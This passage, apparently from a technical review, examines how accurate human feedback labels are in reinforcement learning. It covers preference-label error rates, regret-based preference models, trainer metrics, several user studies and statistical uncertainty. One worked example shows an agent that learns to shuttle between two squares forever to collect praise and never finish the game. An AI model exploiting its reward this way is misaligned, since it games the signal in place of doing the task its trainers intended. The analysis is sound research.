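These experiments distinguish whether a label is correct from how much it helps, although an error rate is often taken to measure both. By the broader standard, which counts any optimal action as correct, a single-policy oracle makes an error every time it marks an optimal action "wrong", yet those errors can speed up learning.

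### When people contradict the reward

Preference labels are usually judged against the task's own reward function. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* used this standard in 2026 and reported error rates of 60 and 55 per cent for two sets of human labels. The Farama Foundation's *Pen* documentation describes the task as turning a pen to a given orientation with Adroit, a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

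Each data set contains only 100 comparisons, according to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), so the percentages have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The true rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent in the first case and from 45 to 65 per cent in the second. The second result is therefore compatible with labels that have no relation to the reward, and the first is only barely incompatible with them.

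The 2026 paper treats the disagreement as human error. That is possible, because the hand has so many joints for a labeller to watch. But *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes the labellers as experts who had specific criteria to apply.

The performance of agents trained on these labels doesn't show whether the labels were informative, because the agents also learned from recordings of the task, including human demonstrations. One method scored about 75 on both data sets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100. Rajaram and colleagues found that scores in individual episodes ranged from below 0 to 179, and that most methods had similar averages, both with the original labels and after they had flipped 20 per cent of them. Training the same agents on random labels would show how much the real ones contribute.

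A second possible explanation is that people applied different criteria from the reward function. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) released the pen labels with *Preference Transformer*, a method for learning from preferences. Their published instructions cover other tasks, but show how such a conflict can arise. In a maze task, labellers had to favour the simulated ant that would reach the goal soonest, but mark down an ant that had fallen over, even if it was closer. A program that judged the same clips by reward chose the closer ant even when it had fallen over, so a labeller who followed the instructions would disagree with the program in every such case.

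Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement in all their tasks and attributed them to the program missing the context of the behaviour. The 2026 researchers saw the same kind of disagreement and attributed it to mistakes by the people. A disagreement rate can't show whether the program or the people were wrong, because it would be the same in either case.

People may also judge decisions where the program judges outcomes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two theories of how people choose between clips. In the standard theory, they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In the alternative, they prefer the one with less regret, which is the value lost through poor decisions:

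regret = sum over all steps of [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ].

Here Q\*(s, a) is the true Q-value of the action the agent took, and V\*(s) is the highest true Q-value in that state. On the five squares, a clip of the agent going down from square 1 to square 3 and a clip of it going up from 3 to 1 are equally good by total reward, which is 0 for both. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 0.19 + 0.17 = 0.36, so the first is better by regret, and it is also the clip that most people would choose.

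The two measures can also disagree about which clip is better. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second loses any reward during the clip, so the first has the higher total. In a grid-world task, regret predicted real people's preferences better than total reward did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that total reward remains popular, partly because it is simpler to learn from and much existing research uses it. If total reward was the standard for the pen clips, some of the "errors" may be sensible judgements about where the movement was heading.

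The remaining possibility is that the reward is a poor reference. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) treats disagreement with people as evidence against the reward function. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient ranges from 1, when a reward function ranks behaviour exactly as a person does, to −1, when it reverses the person's ranking. Without ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree minus the share on which they disagree. On the pen data sets, the reward would score −0.2 and −0.1, and a designer who treated the labellers' judgements as correct would look for a fault in the reward.

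A reward function can even be good for training and still rank clips wrongly. Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning. One method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a score Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. No choice of Φ changes which policy is best. Suppose Φ is 2, 1 and 0 on squares 1, 2 and 3. The clip of the agent going up from square 3 to square 1 then has a total reward of 1.7, and the clip of it going down has −2.1, although going down is still the best policy. Muslimani and colleagues proved that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only when the behaviours being compared start from the same distribution of states, and clips cut from different points in different recordings generally don't.

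Collecting more labels for the same clips would help to distinguish these explanations. If people were guessing or slipping, they would often contradict one another, and also themselves when they saw the same pair a week later. If they were applying a criterion that the reward leaves out, they would agree with one another but still contradict the reward. They could also agree because an awkward camera angle misled them all in the same way, so the experimenter should ask for their reasons too. Rescoring the labels by regret would show how many of the conflicts arise because people judged decisions instead of outcomes.

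To test the reward itself, the experimenter could train an agent on it without human labels and show people how the agent behaves. If they dislike what a high-scoring agent does, the reward doesn't capture what they want. If they are satisfied, the reward may be fine as a goal but unsuited to ranking short clips. Any of these tests would need more than 100 comparisons, and getting the margin of error down to 5 percentage points would take about 400.

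### Choosing a reference

For labels on single actions, the simplest improvement is to accept any action that is nearly as good as the best one. The experimenter sets a tolerance and treats an action as good if V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) does not exceed it. A trainer who approves a different winning move is then not counted as wrong, and the experimenter does not have to change the task so that only one action is best, which Griffith and colleagues did in their hand-labelled games.

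The tolerance must be chosen carefully. On the five squares, going up loses 0.81 in value from square 1, 0.17 from square 2 and 0.19 from square 3. A tolerance of 0.2 would accept upward moves from squares 2 and 3, so a trainer who approved of moving back and forth between them forever would be counted as making no mistakes. Reporting the error rate at two or three tolerances would show how much it depends on the choice. The values must also be accurate for actions that a good policy rarely takes. Q-learning tries these actions least often, so its table may be accurate enough for playing the game but not for judging a trainer.

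Scoring by loss of value avoids a cut-off, because each mistaken label counts in proportion to the value the agent would lose by following it. Suppose two trainers each give 100 labels and make ten mistakes. The first trainer's mistakes are all approvals of going up from square 1, and the second's are all approvals of going up from square 2. Both have an error rate of 10 per cent, but the first trainer's mistakes add up to a loss of 8.1 and the second's to a loss of 1.7. For preference labels, the equivalent is the difference in regret between the two clips, so choosing the slightly worse clip hardly counts. However, any fault in the reward function carries over into these scores, and they change with the discount factor.

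Where no one trusts the reward, experts can decide which labels were right. They should judge the clips without knowing which label came from the trainer and which from the program. They should also see a sample of the cases where the two agreed. If they review only the disagreements, they can clear a trainer of errors but never find new ones, so the error rate can only go down. Experts have their own preferences, like the students who favoured the safe route, so at least two should judge each case independently. How often they disagree indicates how many of the trainer's "mistakes" are matters of opinion.

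## Measuring how often real trainers speak and how often they are right

An experimenter who has a reference policy can measure a real trainer's feedback likelihood L and consistency C from a recorded session. Few researchers check C. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 papers from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from real people. Researchers counted the labels or other feedback that people gave in eight of the papers, but looked at whether the feedback was correct in only two.

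### Recording a session

The log needs an entry for every action, including those that get no label, because L is a share of all actions. Each entry holds the state, the action, and when the action began and ended. Button presses go in a separate list with their own times, and the experimenter matches them to actions afterwards. Keeping the raw times lets the experimenter try a different matching rule later.

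Huang and colleagues match a press to an action if the press comes after the action begins and no later than one second after the action ends, which gives the trainer time to react. If the trainer presses more than once, the majority decides the label, and a tie counts as no label. If the agent acts again within that second, one press can match two actions, so the experimenter should decide beforehand which action the press counts toward.

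The experimenter then compares each action with the reference policy and counts the results. As an illustration, suppose a trainer watches an agent make 100 moves on the five squares, and 60 of them are downward moves, which are always best:

| Agent's move | Labelled "right" | Labelled "wrong" | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (best) | 42 | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| Up | 11 | 14 | 15 | 40 |

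The trainer gave 70 labels, so the estimate of L is 0.7. Of these labels, 42 + 14 = 56 were correct, so the estimate of C is 0.8. The full table is worth publishing because it also separates the two kinds of mistake. This trainer wrongly approved 11 of the 25 labelled upward moves but wrongly criticised only 3 of the 45 labelled downward moves. A fixed-rate trainer with the same C would make both kinds of mistake at the same rate.

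### Five measures of a trainer

Huang and colleagues describe a trainer with five numbers, calculated over all N actions in a session:

- **Frequency** is the share of actions that received a label. It is an estimate of L.
- **Delay** is the average time from the start of the most recent action to the label.
- **Accuracy** is the number of correctly labelled actions divided by N.
- **Strictness** is meant to capture how good an action must be before the trainer approves of it. Each action has a rank r, from 0 for the worst action available in that state to 1 for the best. Strictness is ½ × (average r of the approved actions + average of 1 − r for the disapproved actions).
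- **Bias** is ½ + ½ × ("right" labels / N − best actions / N). A perfect oracle scores 0.5, and a higher score means that the trainer praises more than the agent's behaviour warrants.

The accuracy formula counts silence as not correct, so the trainer in the table has an accuracy of 0.56, although 80 per cent of the labels were right. Huang and colleagues also describe accuracy as a probability "for each provided feedback", which would make it 0.8. Under the printed formula, accuracy is C multiplied by the frequency, so very different trainers can get the same score. A trainer who labels 56 actions out of 100 without a mistake scores 0.56, and so does one who labels all 100 and gets 44 wrong.

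Confusing the two definitions would badly distort a simulation. If an experimenter mistook 0.56 for the value of C and built a fixed-rate trainer with it, each label would provide about 0.03 units of evidence by the Advise formula given earlier, compared with 0.83 at the trainer's real C of 0.8.

Silence affects the bias score too. The trainer in the table gave 53 "right" labels while the agent made 60 best moves, which gives a bias of 0.465, a slight lean towards criticism. But only 45 of the 70 moves that the trainer labelled were best, and the trainer labelled 53 of them "right". The bias over those 70 moves alone is 0.56, a lean towards praise.

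A more serious problem with the strictness formula is that it can give demanding and easy-going trainers the same score. Suppose the agent tries five possible actions equally often. A demanding trainer approves only the best action, while an easy-going trainer disapproves only of the worst. Both score 0.81, because the formula gives a high score to any labels that follow the ranking, regardless of how many actions the trainer approves. Using r instead of 1 − r in the second average would give the demanding trainer 0.69 and the easy-going trainer 0.31.

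Strictness also depends on how the reference ranks the actions that aren't best, and people may rank them differently. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the only three of twelve cards that fitted together under the rules. A wrong choice could still include some of the right cards or satisfy some of the rules. Nine people's scores depended only on the number of right cards, seven people's only on the rules and 20 people's on both. Each person was fairly consistent, and a simple formula fitted to each person's scores explained, on average, 84 per cent of the variation in them. Measuring everyone against a single ranking of the robot's mistakes would still make some of these people look erratic.

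### Twenty-two people and a robot arm

Huang and colleagues used their measures in a study of real trainers. They recruited 24 people on a university campus, nearly all with little or no experience of robots, and excluded two who hadn't followed the instructions. A robot arm held a plastic cup and had to lower it over a small stationary robot. The arm could move in four directions or put the cup down.

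After ten minutes of practice, each person spent 20 minutes labelling ten attempts, with one button for good actions and another for bad ones. The attempts came from five recordings, so everyone judged the same behaviour and the robot did not respond to the labels. The reference for correct labels was a trained agent that caught its target in 90 per cent of 30 test attempts. Since this agent sometimes failed, some labels counted as mistakes may have been correct.

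About half of the 22 people did not label every action (the paper gives 51 per cent, which doesn't match any whole number of people). Nobody responded with zero delay. The bias score leaned slightly towards praise for 90 per cent of the people, even though missing labels can only lower it. People differed more in frequency, delay and accuracy than in bias and strictness.

Most strictness scores fell between 0.5 and 0.7, and Huang and colleagues concluded that people were more lenient than a perfect oracle. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Labels unrelated to the ranking would score about 0.5 by the printed formula, so mistakes, like leniency, would lower a trainer's score towards this range.

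Asking people how they teach would take less work than recording and scoring them. To see whether asking would work, Huang and colleagues had each person watch a simulated trainer and adjust it with sliders until it behaved the way they thought they had when teaching. Seven people set its delay to 0.01 seconds or less, which is far faster than anyone can react, and eight set its accuracy to at least 0.99.

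The researchers checked whether the people who gave themselves higher settings also had higher measured values. They used a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For bias, ρ was 0.634 (p = 0.002), so people had a fair idea of how much they leaned towards praise. The correlations for accuracy (0.332), delay (−0.154) and strictness (−0.011) were not statistically significant. They could not check frequency because the slider went no lower than one label per action, and some people wanted a lower setting.

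These correlations are imprecise because the study had only 22 people. Their rough 95 per cent ranges are −0.10 to 0.66 for accuracy and 0.29 to 0.83 for bias. The study therefore gives good grounds for using self-reports of bias, but it does not show whether people can judge their own accuracy.

### Twenty people and a car in a valley

Bignold and colleagues ran a trial that compared people who judged an agent's actions with people who recommended actions to it. The task was Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must climb the hill on its right to get out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must first back up the left hill to gain speed. At each step, the agent accelerates left, accelerates right or does nothing.

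Ten people gave evaluative advice and ten others gave informative advice. They had half a second to respond at each step, and on average they advised on only about nine steps. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* lists the results for each group, which its researchers used to set up simulated trainers:

| Kind of advice | Advice that was correct (C) | Steps with advice (L) |
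|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | 48.47% | 26.86% |
| Informative | 94.87% | 47.32% |

The accuracy figures here cover only the advice people gave. They would fall to about 13 and 45 per cent under Huang and colleagues' formula, which counts silence as not correct.

How often right-or-wrong labels would be correct by chance depends on how often the agent chose well and how often the trainers approved. In this trial, 66.22 per cent of the evaluative labels were positive. If the agent chose at random among its three actions, it would pick the best one a third of the time, and labels given without looking, with the same share of approvals, would be correct 0.66 × 0.33 + 0.34 × 0.67 = 45 per cent of the time. The real trainers' C of 48 per cent would then be slightly better than chance. For recommendations, guessing among three actions would be right a third of the time, so 95 per cent is far above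 chance.

Bignold and colleagues suspected that late labels had lowered the measured accuracy of evaluative feedback. If so, that accuracy depends on the half-second window as well as people's judgement, and it doesn't show that people can't tell good driving from bad.

Individual trainers' share of positive labels ranged from 57.14 to 100 per cent, so every trainer approved more often than not. The share alone doesn't prove that the trainers were too generous, because the agent may have mostly chosen well. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had more control over what people saw. They showed 14 people recordings of a robot moving a toy, half of them chosen to be clear failures. People still gave an average of 1.71 positive labels for each negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cute one. Some of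 the praise may have been for good moves within a failed attempt.

With ten people in each group, the Mountain Car trial can support only large differences. Even if people within each group had differed as much as possible, with each person either always right or always wrong, the 46-point gap in accuracy would be about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If each person had either always or never given advice, the 20-point gap in how often people gave it would be less than one standard error. Real people surely varied less than this, but how much less matters much more for the gap in advice frequency than for the gap in accuracy.

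The trial's significance tests don't settle the matter. Bignold and colleagues counted p-values of up to 0.1146 as significant, where most researchers would use 0.05. At that threshold, about one comparison in nine would pass by chance. The threshold also equals one of the trial's own p-values, so it can't serve as an independent test of that result.

### How the set-up changes the figures

L depends on both the trainer and how the experimenter asks for feedback. Coroiu and colleagues followed their review with a virtual reality experiment in which people sorted crates in a workshop while a robot fetched and carried for them. Some participants could open a feedback screen whenever they liked to say whether the robot was keeping enough distance. For the others, the screen appeared after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. People gave an average of 5.24 labels when they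 chose the moment and 9.22 when the program prompted them.

Prompting people for feedback produced more labels, but they were less informative. Of the prompted labels, 93 per cent were approvals, compared with 78 per cent of the labels from people who chose when to give feedback. The prompted labels were also less closely related to how safe people said they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval.

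Forty-eight people completed the experiment, but the averages exclude four who never gave any feedback. Excluding them is reasonable for a study of what labels contain, but an estimate of L should include them. If all four were in the group that was free to speak, its average would drop from 5.24 labels to about 4.5.

Accuracy also depends on what the experimenter tells people. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning compared the behaviour of simulated robots. The instructions told them what to look for and how to break ties. Measured against the true reward, 10.8 per cent of their preference labels were wrong with one of the two methods tested and 12.8 per cent with the other. These rates are far below the 55 and 60 per cent reported for the pen labels, but the tasks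 and the people also differed, so the clear instructions may not account for the whole gap. Ten people were too few to show that one method led to fewer mistakes than the other.

### How uncertain an estimate is

An accuracy based on a few dozen labels can be some way from the trainer's true C. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives as the standard deviation of the data divided by the square root of their number. For n independent labels that are each right or wrong, it works out as

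standard error = √( C (1 − C) / n ).

If a trainer is right 70 per cent of the time, an estimate of their accuracy from 50 labels has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065. A range of two standard errors either side runs from 0.57 to 0.83. In Advise, each net label multiplies the odds by 1.3 at C = 0.57 and by 4.9 at C = 0.83.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns against using such ranges with fewer than a few hundred data points. They fail most obviously when a trainer makes no mistakes. If all nine of a trainer's labels are correct, the formula gives a standard error of 0, as if it were certain that the trainer never errs. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every value of C as equally likely gives a much more sensible 95 per cent range, from 0.69 to almost 1.

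The formula also assumes that the labels are independent, and a trainer who misjudges a situation once will often misjudge it again. Suppose the 50 labels come from ten states, with five labels in each. The within-state correlation, ρ, describes how alike the labels in one state are in being right or wrong. (It is a different quantity from the rank correlation above, although both use the same letter.) It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all five are always right or wrong together. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains how to allow for the same problem when pupils come in classes. With m labels per state, the experimenter calculates the design effect,

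DE = 1 + ρ (m − 1),

and divides the number of labels by it. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2. The 50 labels are then worth only about 23 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.065 to 0.096. The range of two standard errors now runs from 0.51 to 0.89, so the trainer could be barely better than chance or very good.

At ρ = 1 the design effect is 5, so the 50 labels give only as much information as ten independent labels, one for each state. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients grouped by medical practice: measuring more than one member of a group has no advantage in this case. Where possible, the experimenter should therefore collect labels in many states instead of many labels in a few. Some repeats are still necessary to estimate ρ.

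The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose ten people give nine labels each, 70 per cent of the labels are right, and the correlation between labels from the same person is 0.2. The 90 labels are then equivalent to about 35 independent ones, and the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 0.078. If the same ten people give 100 labels each, or 1,000 in total, the standard error falls only to 0.066. If 40 more people give nine labels each instead, it falls to 0.035 with only 450 labels in total.

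Collecting more labels per person helps when the aim is to measure those particular trainers, for example to set Ĉ separately for each of them. Describing people in general requires more participants, and having too few is the main weakness of most studies. Of the 20 papers in Coroiu and colleagues' review, ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Only five were larger studies, and none of those recruited people representative of the robots' intended users.

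## Trainers who praise more than they criticise

A fixed-rate trainer approves a bad action as often as it criticises a good one, whereas people lean towards praise. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), found this tendency in one of the first studies of how ordinary people teach a learning agent. They also found that people press the reward button for reasons other than judging the last action.

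### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

Eighteen people played a computer game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could pick up, put down and use flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The game had about 10,000 states. Some moves, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a penalty.

The players could communicate with Sophie only by dragging the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could do at any time. Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning and treated each reward as feedback on what it had just done. The players trained it for as long as they thought necessary and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake it could then bake alone.

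On average, 69.8 per cent of a player's rewards were positive. This could mean that Sophie was doing well, so Thomaz and colleagues looked separately at the first quarter of each session, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Most players already praised more than they criticised. Approval also made up a high share of feedback in the later Mountain Car and toy-moving studies. But nobody compared Sophie's individual actions with a reference policy, so the rate of mistaken praise in this study is unknown.

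In interviews, several players said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also feel bad about punishing an agent, or may give up on criticism because it seems to have no effect. A Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to a negative reward. In a later version of the game, Sophie responded to strong criticism by reversing its last action when it could. Among 97 people who played online, those who trained the reversing Sophie saw an average of 4.4 failed attempts, compared with 6.9 for the others.

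The players also used rewards as hints. The instructions described all messages as feedback, and players could click on an object to show that a message was about it. Yet for eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of these object-specific rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen players rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Since both objects start there, these rewards make more sense as suggestions to pick one up than as feedback on past behaviour. The learning program credited each hint to whatever Sophie had just done.

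A trainer who judges actions accurately can appear error-prone if they also use praise to give hints or encouragement. Suppose a trainer judges actions correctly eight times in nine, but only 45 per cent of their button presses are judgements. The other 55 per cent are positive presses meant as hints or encouragement. A good action then gets praise with probability 0.55 + 0.45 × 8/9 = 0.95, and a bad action gets it with probability 0.55 + 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.60. Nearly all the apparent mistakes in the log are praise for bad actions, and most of that praise was meant as a hint or encouragement.

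Interface design can reduce this excess praise. Cederborg and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which giving people a separate button for encouragement made them less likely to use the evaluation button to encourage the agent. The agent performed better as a result.

### Cobot's users

Cederborg and colleagues cite the 2006 work on Cobot as evidence that people give more positive than negative reward, and that they stop giving positive reward once an agent seems to have learned its task. Cobot was a program that took part in conversations in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. It learned from users who rewarded or punished it for starting word games, raising topics and introducing people to each other.

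Over five months, 254 users gave feedback on only 3,171 of the 63,123 actions that Cobot took on its own initiative, or about 5 per cent. Two of its keenest trainers gave feedback less and less often, even though Cobot had learned to do what they liked. Its developers thought that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding it, but they also noticed that people grew bored with features they had once enjoyed. Silence from a long-standing user could therefore mean either approval or lost interest.

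### One accuracy figure for two kinds of mistake

A trainer who leans towards praise needs two rates instead of one. Let p be the probability that a labelled good action gets "right", and q the probability that a labelled bad action does. For the trainer in the illustration, p = 0.95 and q = 0.60. If half the labelled actions are good, the trainer's consistency is

C = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675.

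C depends on the agent as well as the trainer. Early in training, when perhaps one action in ten is good, the same person has a C of 0.455. When nine in ten are good, C is 0.895. If the agent kept re-estimating C, its estimate would rise as if the trainer were improving, although only the agent had changed. The early period has a worse problem, because with C below 0.5, Advise would treat this person's praise as criticism.

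Even an estimate that is correct on average can mislead. Suppose the trainer labels one bad action 20 times and, as is typical, calls it "right" 12 times and "wrong" 8 times. The net label count Δ is 4. Under Advise's symmetric rule, each net "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.675 / 0.325, or 2.08. Four of them make the odds 18.6 to 1, so the agent gives this bad action a 95 per cent chance of being good.

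The rule with separate rates follows from Bayes' theorem in the same way as the symmetric one. If the action is good, a record of u "right" labels and v "wrong" labels has a probability proportional to p^u (1 − p)^v. If the action is bad, p gives way to q. With equal chances at the start,

P(action is good) = p^u (1 − p)^v / [ p^u (1 − p)^v + q^u (1 − q)^v ].

Setting p = C and q = 1 − C gives back the symmetric rule. Otherwise the difference between the counts is not enough, because the two labels carry different weights. A "right" from this trainer multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58, while a "wrong" divides them by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. Praise is weak evidence because the trainer praises most actions, but criticism is strong evidence because the trainer rarely criticises a good one.

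For the 20 labels, the odds are

1.58^12 × (1/8)^8 ≈ 0.000015,

or about 1 in 68,000 that the action is good. The symmetric rule reached 95 per cent from the same labels. The rule with separate rates rates an action as probably good only if fewer than about 18 per cent of its labels are criticisms, whereas the symmetric rule sets that line at half.

Discounting the trainer more heavily doesn't solve the problem. If the agent lowers its estimate Ĉ to 0.55, the four net labels still give the bad action a 69 per cent chance of being good. Any Ĉ above 0.5 favours the action because the net count is positive, while any Ĉ below 0.5 reverses every label and makes the good actions look bad. The agent needs to give praise less weight and criticism more, which it can't do with a single value of Ĉ.

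The trainer who leans towards praise is a better teacher than a fixed-rate trainer with the same C, but only for an agent that has the right model of the trainer. By the measure used earlier for Advise, one label from this trainer gives an average of 0.44 units of evidence if the agent knows both rates and half the labelled actions are good, compared with 0.26 units for a fixed-rate trainer with C = 0.675.

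### When the agent still ranks the actions correctly

An agent doesn't need accurate probabilities to behave well, as long as it ranks the best action highest. Suppose the trainer labels a good and a bad action 20 times each. The good action will typically get 19 "right" and 1 "wrong", a net count of 18, while the bad one gets a net count of 4. Under the version of Advise that assumes a single best action, the odds in favour of the good action are 2.08 to the power of 14, or about 28,000 to 1. The symmetric rule overrates the bad action, but the agent still chooses the good one.

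The order reverses if the agent has never tried the good action while the trainer was watching. The good action's net count is then 0, and the labels favour the bad action by 18.6 to 1. The bad action also leads whenever it has more than four and a half times as many labels as the good one, because each label adds an average of 0.9 to the good action's net count and 0.2 to the bad action's.

A live agent can easily produce such an imbalance, since people label what it does. If it tries the bad action first, the praise makes it repeat the action, which brings more praise. After 100 labels the bad action has a net count of about 20, and the good one would need about 22 labels to match that. With a fixed-rate trainer at C = 0.675, the bad action's net count would instead fall every few labels, and the agent would soon switch to another action.

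Adding labels to the reward is riskier still, as the game on five squares shows. If the trainer labels every move and the agent counts "right" as 1 and "wrong" as −1, downward moves earn 0.9 on average and upward moves earn 0.2. From square 3, the agent can go down and collect the final reward of 1 plus the usual praise, for a total of 1.9. It can also move back and forth between squares 3 and 2 forever. With a discount of 0.9 per move, each round trip is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01, and the endless series of trips is worth 5.3, so the agent learns never to finish the game.

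A fixed-rate trainer with the same C would give upward moves an average of −0.35 and downward moves an average of 0.35. Shuttling would be worth −0.18 and finishing 1.35, so the agent would finish, and a test with that trainer would not reveal the problem.

### Modelling praise, criticism and silence

The direct remedy is to estimate p and q separately. For the trainer in the earlier table of 100 moves, p is 42/45 = 0.93 and q is 11/25 = 0.44. But these estimates use only the labelled moves, and trainers also differ in which moves they leave unlabelled.

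*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) observes that some trainers use silence to show whether an action was correct. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, counted how common such habits were in two online studies. They sorted 227 training sessions by whether correct and incorrect actions got an explicit label more than half the time:

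| Strategy | Correct actions | Incorrect actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | usually labelled | usually silence | 125 |
| Balanced | usually labelled | usually labelled | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | usually silence | usually labelled | 6 |
| Inactive | usually silence | usually silence | 3 |

In 55 per cent of the sessions, the trainer mostly rewarded good actions and gave no feedback on bad ones. Loftin and colleagues compare this to dog training, where a dog learns that it did something wrong when the trainer withholds a treat. Some people took part in more than one session, so the figures are for sessions, not individuals.

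Their model splits the trainer's response into two steps. The trainer first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seemed correct, or μ⁻ after one that seemed incorrect. The probability of silence is therefore

- (1 − ε) μ⁺ + ε μ⁻ if the action was correct, and
- ε μ⁺ + (1 − ε) μ⁻ if it was incorrect.

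Loftin and colleagues give μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9 as an example of a reward-focused trainer. If ε is also 0.1, silence follows 18 per cent of correct actions and 82 per cent of incorrect ones, so each silence divides the odds that the action was correct by about 4.6. For a balanced trainer with μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1, silence is equally likely after correct and incorrect actions, so it carries no information. For a punishment-focused trainer, silence makes it more likely that the action was correct. An agent that interprets silence the same way for every trainer, as in the Pac-Man comparisons, will misinterpret some of them.

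In the model, silence alone can also tilt a trainer's feedback towards praise. With the same numbers, the reward-focused trainer praises 9 per cent of incorrect actions by mistake, correctly criticises another 9 per cent and ignores the rest. Half the labels on incorrect actions are therefore praise, so the trainer would look like a poor judge from the labels alone, despite misjudging only one action in ten.

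Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on the model. SABL is given the trainer's strategy, and I-SABL infers it during training. In their user studies, both learned from less feedback than algorithms that treat labels as numerical reward. However, the model has a single error rate ε for good and bad actions, so it can't represent a trainer who knowingly praises bad actions to be encouraging. To include such trainers, a model needs separate probabilities of praise, criticism and silence for good actions and for bad ones. Each set of three adds up to 1, so there are four numbers to estimate for each trainer, compared with two for C and L.

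Estimating the trainer's behaviour on good and bad actions separately takes more data than estimating C alone. Fifty independent labels give an estimate of C = 0.675 with a standard error of 0.066. If 25 of those labels fall on bad actions, the standard error of q is 0.098. The weight of a criticism is harder still to estimate, because it depends on how often the trainer criticises good actions. If the true rate is 5 per cent, 25 labels on good actions have a 28 per cent chance of including no criticism. The estimated rate would then be 0, and a single "wrong" would rule an action out permanently. Adding one imaginary "right" and one imaginary "wrong" to the counts avoids this, and gives an estimated rate of 1 in 27. Measuring the true rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points would take about 475 labelled good actions.

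Few volunteers will give that many labels. The experimenter can reduce the number needed by starting with the average rates of earlier trainers and adjusting them as each new trainer's labels arrive. The experimenter can also include clear mistakes in the practice session, because a session in which the agent mostly does well contains little information about q. Estimating silence also depends on the trainer's consistency. *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) notes that an agent may be able to learn from missing feedback if the trainer keeps to one strategy, but Cobot's users changed theirs, falling silent as it improved.

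### Evidence that the harm can be small

The symmetric rule has still worked with real people. In the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, it sped up learning with C fixed at 0.7. The volunteers may have praised only slightly more than they criticised, or the rule may have worked despite a strong bias towards praise.

The set-up also protected the agent from the effects of too much praise. The volunteers judged recorded games, so the agent's early preferences did not affect which moves they labelled, and it could not keep receiving praise for a bad habit. The recorded moves were better than random ones, so even indiscriminate praise would tend to help. Neither protection applies when an agent chooses its own moves in front of a trainer.

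Sophie did choose its own moves, and 17 of the 18 players still taught it to bake the cake, even though its learning program treated every hint and encouragement as reward. The players could train it for as long as they wanted, and MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the study, says that their strategies greatly affected how long training took. The study had no comparison group with unbiased rewards, so it can't show how much the extra praise lengthened training.

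## Errors that cluster in particular situations

Collecting more labels averages out the errors of a simulated trainer that flips labels at random at a fixed rate, but not the mistakes that people repeat in particular situations, such as when they misunderstand a move or judge clips that look alike.

### Two trainers who are right 80 per cent of the time

As an illustration, suppose two trainers each label one action in every state, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. The first makes random errors. The second is always right in 80 per cent of the states and always wrong in the other 20 per cent. The table shows how often most of the labels in a state are wrong:

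| Labels per state | Random errors | Always wrong in some states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 20% |

The trainers also differ in how badly they mislead an agent that uses Advise. If errors are random and each state gets five labels, most wrong majorities are three to two. Advise then gives the wrong answer a probability of 80 per cent, and a few more labels will usually correct it. All five labels are wrong in only about one state in 3,000.

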